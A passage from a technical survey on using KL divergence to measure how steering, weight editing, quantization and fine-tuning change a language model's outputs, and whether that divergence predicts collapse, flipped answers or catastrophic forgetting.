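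Such a limit is strict where the model has only one sensible continuation and loose where it has several. If it is proportional to entropy, a choice between two equally likely tokens gets about 12 times the allowance of a choice between tokens at 99% and 1%. That seems a reasonable way to protect punctuation and formatting while leaving room for real choices. But the evidence is one person's experience with small models, reported without figures comparing the limits. The final version also changed both the distance and the scaling, so KL scaled the same way might have worked just as well.

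### Limits on individual tokens

A search of recent preprints found no test of a steering budget based on a high percentile of token KL, and so no direct evidence on whether limiting the 99th percentile would prevent incoherent text better than limiting the mean. A useful test would have to compare vectors with the same mean KL but different tails, or steer strongly enough that the square law no longer holds. While the law holds, the choice of limit makes no difference for a single vector.

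The closest method that uses KL is *Neural Procedural Memory*, which caps the divergence at every token rather than at a percentile of tokens. It chooses the steering strength for each token as the model writes, so the cap holds even on unusual prompts, which could exceed a budget set on neutral sentences. This requires computing next-token probabilities at more than one strength, which takes extra time. The cap also limits useful changes as much as harmful ones, and 0.1 nats per token still permits a total of 50 nats over 500 tokens.

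Vogels and colleagues set their limit at a percentile of distances between hidden states. The limit applies to every steered token, so it doesn't allow 5% of them to exceed it. It restricts how abnormal the hidden state is, not how much the output changes. A state typical of refusing a request can lie well within the limit and still change a near-certain "Sure" to a near-certain "Sorry", a divergence of several nats.

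## Editing and compressing weights

Steering lasts only as long as the developer keeps adding the vector, but editing and compression overwrite the model's weights, so they can affect every later prompt, including those nobody thought to measure. An edit should change only one fact, and compression should shrink the model without changing its behavior.

### How ROME changes a fact

ROME, the early method that rewrites one weight matrix, came out of an experiment on where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the subject's name so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Apart from states just before the answer, those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's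 name did the most to recover it.

ROME treats a weight matrix W at that point as a lookup table. A vector representing the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector carrying facts about it (the value) comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Average the keys that "Space Needle" produces after 50 short random openings, and call the result k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris".
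3. Change W so that k* produces v*, with the smallest possible total squared change to the values of other keys.

Step 2 includes a divergence penalty. The search minimises

−ln P(Paris | prompt about the location) + KL(modified‖reference) after "Space Needle is a"

where the modified model is the original with the trial value swapped in. Without the second term, the search might get the answer "Paris" by turning the Space Needle into a French museum. If the original model continues "Space Needle is a" with "tower", a value that changes this to "museum" incurs a penalty.

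The penalty covers one next-token prediction about the edited subject, and it applies before the weights change. After step 3, text with any other key k produces the value

Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone. If it is 0.05 for some other tower, that tower's value shifts by 5% of the full change. The KL term doesn't measure such shifts. Step 3 keeps them small only in total over the Wikipedia sample, so a few keys can still move a long way.

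### Single edits that break a model

Researchers usually check an edit on very few prompts. *HoReN* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each edit comes with the original question, a paraphrase, and one unrelated question whose answer should stay the same.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied edits from COUNTERFACT, a large set of false facts, to three models, starting from the original weights each time. With the editing method ROME, a single edit destroyed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 in 21. In one case, GPT-J wrote meaningless text after an edit taught it that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

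Two of their edits to GPT-2 XL show how misleading the unrelated question can be. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and guessing scores 50% on it.

| Edit | Unrelated answer unchanged? | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.39 | 70.8% |
| Maker of the product Motion: Apple to Microsoft | Yes | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Home of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | No | 68.38 | 70.8% |

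The first edit passed the check and ruined the model. The second failed it and did no visible damage.

Yang and colleagues propose using perplexity to detect collapse. In work on steering, perplexity usually comes from a model scoring generated text, so repetition can lower it. Here the edited model scores sentences written by people, so its own repetition can't affect the result. Fifty sentences were enough to detect the collapses. The rise in perplexity from 68 to 6,275 means the average log probability per token fell by 4.5 nats, so the mean KL on the same sentences would almost certainly have been enormous too. The problem in this case was the choice of measurement prompts, since an average was adequate to show the collapse.

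To test whether perplexity can reveal collapse, Yang and colleagues made 23 versions of each model, with perplexities ranging from normal to around 50,000, and ran up to six benchmarks on each. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every benchmark (p < 0.01 for each rank correlation). The correlations were weaker for two question-answering tests, where scores had already fallen to chance at moderate perplexities. A strong correlation is easy to get over such a wide range, so the result supports using perplexity to detect collapse, which is all they recommend, but not to rank two healthy models.

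Earlier researchers may have overlooked these collapses because they tested samples of edits or reported averages. Fewer than 1% of the edits caused a collapse, too few to noticeably change an average over thousands of edits. The relevant tail is in the distribution across edits, so a developer has to check each edit; no percentile of token divergence within one edited model would reveal that tail.

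Milder side effects can also depend on the prompt. Yang and colleagues cite Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), who found that adding text about an edit to an unrelated prompt makes the model more likely to answer with the edit's target. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might also place another tower there if the prompt mentions the Space Needle first, even if it answers the question correctly without that mention.

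### Long series of edits

Real use would require many edits to the same model. Yang and colleagues collected the 107 facts whose edits had broken at least one model and applied those edits in sequence with four editing methods. With almost every combination of method and model, the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, but only 23 of its 107 edits took effect.

Which facts were edited mattered as much as how many. After 107 ordinary edits with ROME, Llama 2's perplexity had gone from 37.3 to 37.5 and its benchmark scores had hardly changed, so a developer who tested only ordinary facts would have judged ROME safe. After the 107 hard edits, its perplexity was about 100 billion. In the hard cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was mostly a single common word at the start of the prompt.

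Protecting old knowledge gets harder as edits accumulate. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) points out that preserving all of it requires a growing set of constraints, while looser constraints allow edits to damage it again. The paper instead treats editing as a running least-squares problem. Other recent methods restrict how the weights may move. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits gradually distort the dominant directions of the weight matrices, which general abilities depend on, and removes the parts of each update that interfere with those directions.

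*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) compared editing methods that keep working over long series of edits and found that they share a normalisation step. Removing this step caused immediate collapse. With it, updates stay limited in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another. If 10,000 updates of length 1 are exactly perpendicular, they move the weights a total distance of 100, compared with 10,000 if they all point the same way.

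These restrictions concern the weights, and a small movement in the weights can still cause a large change in some output. *CrispEdit* (2026) limits a divergence between outputs more directly. It measures, on text that represents general capabilities, how much the training loss has curved away from its starting point:

loss after the edit − loss before − the change that the initial slope predicts

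This is a Bregman divergence, and it equals KL(reference‖modified) if the loss is the usual next-token loss and the slope is taken with respect to the logits. CrispEdit approximates it by a quadratic, as in the square law for steering, and looks for edits in directions where the quadratic is nearly flat. According to the paper, AlphaEdit, a popular earlier method, amounts to a more conservative version of the same constraint. CrispEdit's limit is an average over the chosen text, so it doesn't protect a rare prompt.

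*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference training to stop the model from overfitting to the edited sentences. It reports better generalisation and less degradation than existing methods after about 5,000 edits. Such results call for caution because accuracy on unrelated questions did not reveal most of the drift in the edits by Liu and colleagues.

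### What a compression report contains

Developers compress models mainly by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds most weights to a nearby value. People who publish compressed models often report percentiles of token KL, unlike most people who train or edit models.

The usual tool is part of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It first runs the reference model over a text, by convention the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It saves the logits at each position to a file, which takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3. The tool then runs the compressed model on the same text and computes KL(reference‖modified) at each position. It prints the mean, median, maximum, 99th and 99.9th percentiles and several low percentiles, along with the share of positions where both models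 have the same most probable token. It also prints how much the probability of the actual next token rose or fell. Older reports may show the 99th percentile twice where the 90th should appear, a mistake that llama.cpp's *fix KLD percentile output* corrected.

The documentation gives these results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Format | Mean KL (nats) | Same top token | Largest fall in the next token's probability |
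|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 24 points |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 68 points |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.031 | 91.9% | 99 points |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.45 | 71.1% | 100 points |

Compressing the weights to 4 bits, a popular setting, produces a mean divergence of only 0.031 nats. At one position, however, the compressed model gave almost no probability to a token that the reference model had predicted with near certainty.

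Rounding and software errors can distort the smallest figures. The tool rounds the saved logits to save space, so the uncompressed model scores 0.00055 nats against its own saved copy, which is 40% of the 8-bit figure. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that PyTorch's built-in function understated the mean KL of two nearly lossless 8-bit models by 19% and 4%, and returned impossible negative values for 30% and 12% of tokens.

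### When the mean and the tail disagree

*Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the full set of statistics for eleven compressed versions of Llama 4 Scout. Four of them appear below, with KL in nats.

| Version | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ3_XXS | 0.164 | 0.056 | 1.60 | 4.23 | 28.2 | 84.3% |
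| UD-Q2_K_XL | 0.185 | 0.060 | 1.84 | 4.21 | 23.3 | 83.4% |
| Q2_K_L | 0.217 | 0.067 | 2.11 | 11.7 | 24.2 | 82.9% |
| IQ2_S | 0.361 | 0.141 | 3.24 | 6.69 | 17.6 | 76.7% |

Q2_K_L has a lower mean, median and 99th-percentile divergence than IQ2_S, but its 99.9th percentile is far higher, at 11.7 nats. If the reference model was certain of a token, a divergence of that size means the compressed model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 120,000. One position in a thousand diverges at least that much. Those positions add at least 0.012 nats to the mean, only about 5% of it, so they are hard to detect from the mean. A second Q2_K_L file, made with different software settings, has a 99.9th percentile of 12.8 nats, so the problem seems to come from the format.

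The version with the lowest mean divergence also has the highest maximum of the eleven. According to the post, this isn't a concern because that version's 99.9th percentile is reasonable. That seems fair for casual use, since a maximum can depend on a single position, but someone who needs a limit on the worst case would have to examine the position where the maximum occurred.

Compression can also concentrate drift in a small share of positions. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) reports an 8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B with a mean divergence of 0.0139 nats, a 95th percentile of 0.0045 and a 99th of 0.030. Even if the lowest 95% of positions all had a divergence of 0.0045 and the next 4% all had 0.030, together they would contribute only 0.0055 nats to the mean, so the worst 1% must account for at least 60% of it. The same page lists a 6-bit version of a sibling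 model with a similar mean, 0.0104, but a median six times as high and a maximum of 3.1 nats instead of 21.2. The 8-bit version is close to a real counterpart of model B and the 6-bit version to one of model A, although the 6-bit version was compared with an 8-bit copy instead of the original.

Some publishers of compressed models now use tail divergence to choose compression settings. In *gguf benchmarks*, Unsloth plots the 99.9th percentile of KL divergence when deciding which parts of a model can be stored in fewer bits. This shows that the statistic is practical, but not that it predicts quality better than the mean.

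### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Changed probabilities matter to users only if they change what the model writes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by at most 2 percentage points, but five of them produced many flips, up to 13.6% of answers.

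The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, which is odd because a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the gap for the largest Llama 2 model averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain 18, so accuracy would fall by 1.2 points even though 48 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

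KL divergence and the number of flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. Compression also seemed to hurt longer answers. On MT-Bench conversations, GPT-4 rated the largest Llama 2 model 7.43 and its compressed versions between 6.80 and 7.23. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the ratings. The same noise makes the smaller losses hard to interpret.

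A correlation on one benchmark isn't enough to convert a reported KL into a number of changed decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked for such a conversion in 802 compressed or randomly perturbed copies of 19 models, counting the positions where the most probable token changed. The share of these positions was typically 1.05 times the mean total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. The share also grew roughly with the square root of mean KL, but the multiplier varied fourfold between models and texts.

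Much of that variation comes from averaging. A small disturbance moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but KL grows with the square of that size. The square root therefore has to be taken at each position before averaging, whereas reports average the KL first. Suppose models A and B both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats. On Felicio's figures, a model with that mean typically changes its top token at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Model A's drift is evenly spread, so it should fall in that range. Model B differs from the reference at only 0.2% of positions, so its top token can't change at more than that.

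Felicio compared pairs of compressed models measured on different models and texts. In 11% of cases, mean KL was lower for the model with more changed tokens, while total variation made this error in 1% of cases. A developer who wants to know how many decisions changed may therefore gain more by replacing KL with total variation than by replacing the mean with a percentile.

### Whether the tail predicts task scores

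*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean with the tail most directly. It tests 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, on coding, mathematics, instruction following and other skills. The table shows the rank correlation between each summary of KL on WikiText and the overall score. A summary that was useful as a warning sign would have a strongly negative correlation.

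| Summary of KL | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, 17 closest to the original | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, 16 closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Median | −0.69 | +0.03 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 90th percentile | −0.71 | +0.01 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 99th percentile | −0.75 | −0.11 | −0.86 | −0.21 |

The 99th percentile did slightly better than the mean for Qwen and no better for Devstral. All the summary statistics identified badly damaged models, but none could rank the good ones.

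The lack of a significant correlation among the models closest to the original is partly due to how Nikolić and colleagues chose that group. They set the cut-off at a KL below which the correlation was not significant. They found much the same when they repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but those scores differ so little that benchmark noise may decide their order. Each group also had only 16 to 22 models, so the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation.

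The explanation for the zero correlation between mean KL and score is more convincing than the correlation itself. KL measured how much had changed, while the score depended on whether the changes helped. Among the models closest to the original, mean KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed outcomes for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but no significant correlation with the share of changes that were improvements.

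Average KL was also a poor predictor of whether a model would answer an individual prompt correctly. On coding problems, it was only 8% to 22% higher for a model's wrong answers than for its right ones. When exactly one of two compressed models solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

The study doesn't settle the case for extreme percentiles. It didn't test the maximum or the 99.9th percentile, where the Llama 4 versions switched order. It also used an average score as its outcome, which a rare, severe failure hardly affects. A better test would count such failures directly.

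### From rounding errors to training

Compression results are a limited guide to the effects of training, because rounding errors are not directed toward a goal. Felicio found that most compression methods changed the gap between the top two tokens much as random noise of the same strength did. Where that gap was small, the errors narrowed it about as often as they widened it. Training, by contrast, shifts the probabilities of many tokens in whichever direction earns reward.

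A developer can measure a trained model's drift the way llama.cpp does, by saving the original model's probabilities and computing percentiles of the divergence from them on exactly the same text. The point about square roots also applies, because it depends on the arithmetic of KL and not on what caused the change.

These conversion rates don't carry over to training. In Felicio's calculation, only half of all disturbances can change the top token, because the other half strengthen the first choice. For the same average disturbance, training that pushed every near-tie towards the second choice would change about twice as many tokens, while training that always strengthened the first choice would change none. Random errors also correct almost as many answers as they spoil, so the changes nearly cancel, but training can make nearly all of them go one way, whether towards better mathematics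 or towards exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Thresholds for safe drift have the same weakness. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed models by controlled amounts and found that benchmark accuracy held as long as mean KL stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell first on mathematics and code. The threshold is a sensible target for compression, but in a model modified by training, a mean KL that small still allows a very rare behaviour to become common in long responses.

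The choice of text for measuring divergence matters more after training than after rounding. Rounding alters weights throughout the model, so divergence on ordinary Wikipedia articles gives a reasonable first estimate of the damage, though the damage may be greater on code or mathematics. Training can transform a model's answers to one kind of request while leaving even the 99.9th percentile of divergence on WikiText close to zero.

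## Does divergence predict lost capabilities?

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A developer who trains a model on chemistry questions can check a few benchmarks afterwards, but can't test everything the model used to do. It would help if divergence on the chemistry questions predicted losses on other tasks. In 2025 a group at MIT reported that it does, but later tests have given mixed results.

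### A proposed law of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate correct answers from another source, often a stronger model, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, repeating each experiment under many settings without a KL penalty. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

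At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models lost much more. SFT on the chemistry questions produced much the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one quantity that would account for forgetting under both methods, and chose the mean KL(reference‖modified) on the new task's prompts. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

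### The digit experiment

Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tested a smaller version of the problem. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using 500 images of each. An extra input indicated which kind of image the network was given. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to label clothing it lost.

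In the digit task, an answer is correct if it has the same parity as the digit pictured, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate, just as a chemistry question can have many good answers. One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 and 4 for even numbers, and 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 results across 15 learning rates, several training schedules and checkpoints saved during training.

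The methods differed in how much forgetting they caused at a given accuracy, but their results fell on a single curve when plotted against KL(reference‖modified). A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network, which they call the oracle. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. The oracle removes the odd digits and raises each even digit to 20%, so KL(modified‖reference) is 0.22 nats. A network that always answers 0 is just as accurate, but its KL is 1.83 nats. SFT on answers sampled from the oracle caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the best evidence that the target distribution matters more than the training method. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement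 learning also matched that network's trade-off.

The same calculation may explain why reinforcement learning drifts less. If the original network answers repeatedly and a developer keeps only the correct answers, those answers follow the oracle's distribution. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward does something similar in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the accurate model with the lowest KL(modified‖reference). Real networks don't meet those conditions, and the oracle still beat reinforcement learning in the digit experiment. The theorem also doesn't cover KL(reference‖modified), which best predicted forgetting. The order matters because KL(reference‖modified) is infinite for any perfectly accurate network if the original gave wrong digits some probability.

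Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways, because it trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers tested two other methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and the other was an offline method that used wrong answers written by another model. On the chemistry questions, the first behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the second behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own answers was therefore what kept KL and forgetting low.

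### The rival predictors

The digit experiment required little compute, which made it practical to test other explanations. The table shows the share of variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each quantity explained.

| Quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(reference‖modified) on the digits | 96% |
| KL(modified‖reference) on the digits | 93% |
| Total variation on the digits | 80% |
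| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 56% |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 55% |
| Change in hidden activations, sum of absolute values | 52% |

Total variation did worse than KL, although it was the better guide to changed tokens in Felicio's compression experiments. One possible reason is that total variation almost stops rising while training continues, so if the weights keep moving, it barely reflects the change, while KL keeps growing. For example, when the network that learns to answer 0 for every even number gives 0 a probability of 99% and splits the rest equally among the other nine digits, total variation is 0.83 and KL(reference‖modified) is 3.6 nats. When the probability of 0 reaches 99.99%, total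 variation is only 0.84, but the KL roughly doubles to 7.5 nats.

Another proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates to rounding. In the low-precision format common in training, many updates were too small to change the stored weights. With higher precision, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

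All the output measures in the table are averages over images, so the comparison shows that mean KL beat other averages but not whether it would beat a tail statistic, such as a percentile or a maximum.

### Why drift on one task might damage another

The old and new tasks share weights, so an update made for one usually affects the other. For small changes, KL is roughly a weighted sum of the squared weight changes, as in the square law for steering, and how much each change counts depends on the prompts. If the model's outputs on the old and new tasks' prompts are sensitive to the same weights, KL rises on both sets of prompts together.

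The KL divergence can be small on new-task prompts and large on old-task prompts. For example, changing the two weights of a toy model by a and b might give a KL of ½a² + 0.005b² on new-task prompts and 0.005a² + ½b² on old-task prompts. Changing only the first weight, by 0.1, gives a KL of 0.005 nats on the new task and 0.00005 on the old one. Changing only the second weight, by 1, gives the same 0.005 nats on the new task but 0.5 on the old one, which is 10,000 times larger than with the first change.

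The proposed law therefore depends on which directions training takes. In the digit experiment, the training steps that changed the digit outputs most also tended to point in the direction that increased errors on clothing. This is consistent with the two tasks sharing weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the mechanism.

Guaranteeing a limit on how far an old task's score can fall requires measuring KL on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit by applying Pinsker's inequality to the sequence KL(reference‖modified) on old-task prompts, where the reference is the model before the new training. If scores range from 0 to 1, responses are 500 tokens long, and KL averages 0.0001 nats per token, the score can fall by at most 16 percentage points. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar limit for any held-out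 task, again with KL measured on that task's prompts.

Some researchers now measure drift this way. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), for instance, computes KL(reference‖modified) on the tasks the model is supposed to retain. This approach loses the main attraction of the proposed law, which needed no old-task data. It still has an advantage over a benchmark, because it requires prompts but no correct answers.

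### Eighteen runs that only partly agree

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The models were trained on instruction following, the MMLU exam, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one case, a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

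They then tested the link with KL on two smaller models. In the table, "Self-SFT" means training on correct answers written by the original model, while plain SFT used answers from a much larger model. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by KL(reference‖modified), estimated on 100 examples from the new task. The KL values for Countdown are presumably totals over whole responses, because they are so large.

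| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (KL 52) | 26.2 (KL 61) | 1.6 (KL 2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (KL 39) | 28.9 (KL 48) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (KL 797) | 24.2 (KL 1,255) | −0.6 (KL 71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (KL 25) | 6.2 (KL 48) | 0.6 (KL 1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |
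| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (KL 896) | 29.5 (KL 847) | 0.9 (KL 35) |

Over all 18 runs, KL and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52. In every row, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But the relation mostly disappears between the two kinds of SFT, where the model with the higher KL had more forgetting in only two of the six rows.

The rows also show why a fixed ceiling on KL wouldn't carry over from one task to another. The Qwen model lost 14 points after self-SFT on MMLU, at a KL of 3.0, while GRPO on Countdown brought the Llama model to a KL of 71 without any loss. Response length probably explains part of the difference. Taking the logarithm of each KL reduces the influence of the huge Countdown values but raises the correlation only to 0.62.

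### Learning from documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models to absorb facts from documents, without rewards for right or wrong answers. The KUP collection held 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted facts the models had already learned, and BioASQ held 3,226 biomedical documents. They proposed a method in which the model learns to predict each sentence without its context as well as the original model does with that context, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and several variants.

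For two models, they correlated the mean token KL on the training documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics. Each figure below is based on six trained models.

| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | News (KUP) | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 8B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | News (KUP) | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | −0.55 | −0.40 |

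Padmanabhan and colleagues say these results challenge the proposed law, but they also warn that the samples are small. That warning deserves more weight than the signs of the correlations, because with six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight comes close. A measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Still, the results make a relation as tight as the one in the digit experiment unlikely for this kind of training.

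It was easier to predict which abilities a model would lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model with its version from before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. Fine-tuning tended to do the most damage to the abilities that this earlier training had improved most, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The Llama model's instruction-following score had risen from 16% to 85% in that training. Fine-tuning on the news passages lowered it to 68%, while the model's scores on several broad reasoning and knowledge tests changed by only a point or two. A single KL figure can't show which abilities were damaged, because it doesn't distinguish one ability from another.

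### What could explain the disagreement

The order of the two models in the KL divergence probably explains little. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. used the same order, and in the digit experiment both orders predicted forgetting almost equally well.

Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. A model that learns an invented fact has to give high probability to words it previously gave very low probability, so its KL on the document rises even if it loses nothing else. Suppose a news passage changes the head of a company, and the model raises the new name from 0.1% to 90%. KL(modified‖reference) at that token is then at least 5.9 nats, all of it needed for the change the developer wanted. A higher KL on documents may therefore partly reflect better learning. In the digit experiment, the network already gave reasonable probability to correct answers, so any large movement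 was avoidable.

The measurement prompts differ too. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured drift on the documents, which neither model wrote, but the old abilities appear in answers to questions. These two kinds of text may depend on different weights, as in the two-weight example. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is a usable proxy only when the new and old tasks are close.

The range of models compared may matter most. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate widely and included checkpoints from the middle of training. A higher learning rate or a longer run usually increases both KL and forgetting, so a wide sweep produces a strong correlation between them. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that losses in different old abilities were highly correlated across such settings, including 34 for each new task on a 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate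 test on a Llama model, larger learning rates led to larger losses. In those conditions, almost any measure of how hard the model was trained should predict forgetting to some extent. In the digit experiment, though, KL predicted forgetting better than the other measures did on the same sweep. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the fine-tuning variants of one model on one dataset, which removes much of the variation in how hard the models were trained.

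Two other papers fit this reading. *GFT* (2026) trained a small mathematics model with SFT, GRPO and its own method. SFT had the highest mean KL on the training data and forgot the most, while the other two had low KL and forgot little. This comparison is again between very different methods. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tracked individual methods through training. Under an evolutionary method, which searches by making random changes to the weights, old-task accuracy fell as KL rose. Under GRPO, old-task accuracy stayed stable even as KL varied. The paper concludes that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting than earlier work suggested.

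### Penalising KL does not reliably prevent forgetting

If drift on the new task causes forgetting, penalizing that drift should reduce forgetting. The oracle result supports this for digits, but the evidence from language models is much weaker.

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without its KL penalty, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on fresh answers from the model itself. SFT could also avoid most forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written once before training were not enough.

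*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL(modified‖reference) penalty to SFT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues also got mixed results with a weight of 0.1. On the news passages, the penalty prevented most of the decline in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction following, which scored 73% originally, 70% with the penalty and 64% without it. But the Llama model scored lower with the penalty (65%) than without it (68%).

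Luo, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget badly. They took models that handle images and text and trained them on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. GRPO's penalty didn't stop the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. Their alternative records which weights changed most during earlier tasks and discourages further changes to them, as a substitute for measuring KL on old prompts. It reduced forgetting, but the digit experiment gives some reason for caution about weight-based measures. Even weight changes scaled by their importance to the old task explained only 58% of the variation in that experiment.

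These results mean that a developer who sees KL correlate with forgetting can't assume that forcing KL down will preserve the model's capabilities. They don't refute a link between drift and forgetting, because a penalty on new-task prompts doesn't stop the model from drifting on other prompts, and most of the penalties used KL(modified‖reference), which is less sensitive to lost behaviour.

### Predicting the loss in one new model

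A developer with one newly trained model needs to estimate what that model has lost, and a correlation across many models can be too weak for this. If KL explains 71% of the variation in capability losses, the typical prediction error is still 54% of their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the typical error is about 5 points.

KL predicts the loss less well in the 18 runs by Chen and colleagues. A straight line fitted to these runs predicts the loss from KL with a typical error of about 11 points, compared with about 12 for guessing the average every time. Whether a run used GRPO explains 53% of the variation, twice as much as its KL does. For these models, then, KL mostly indicated the training method, which the developer already knows.

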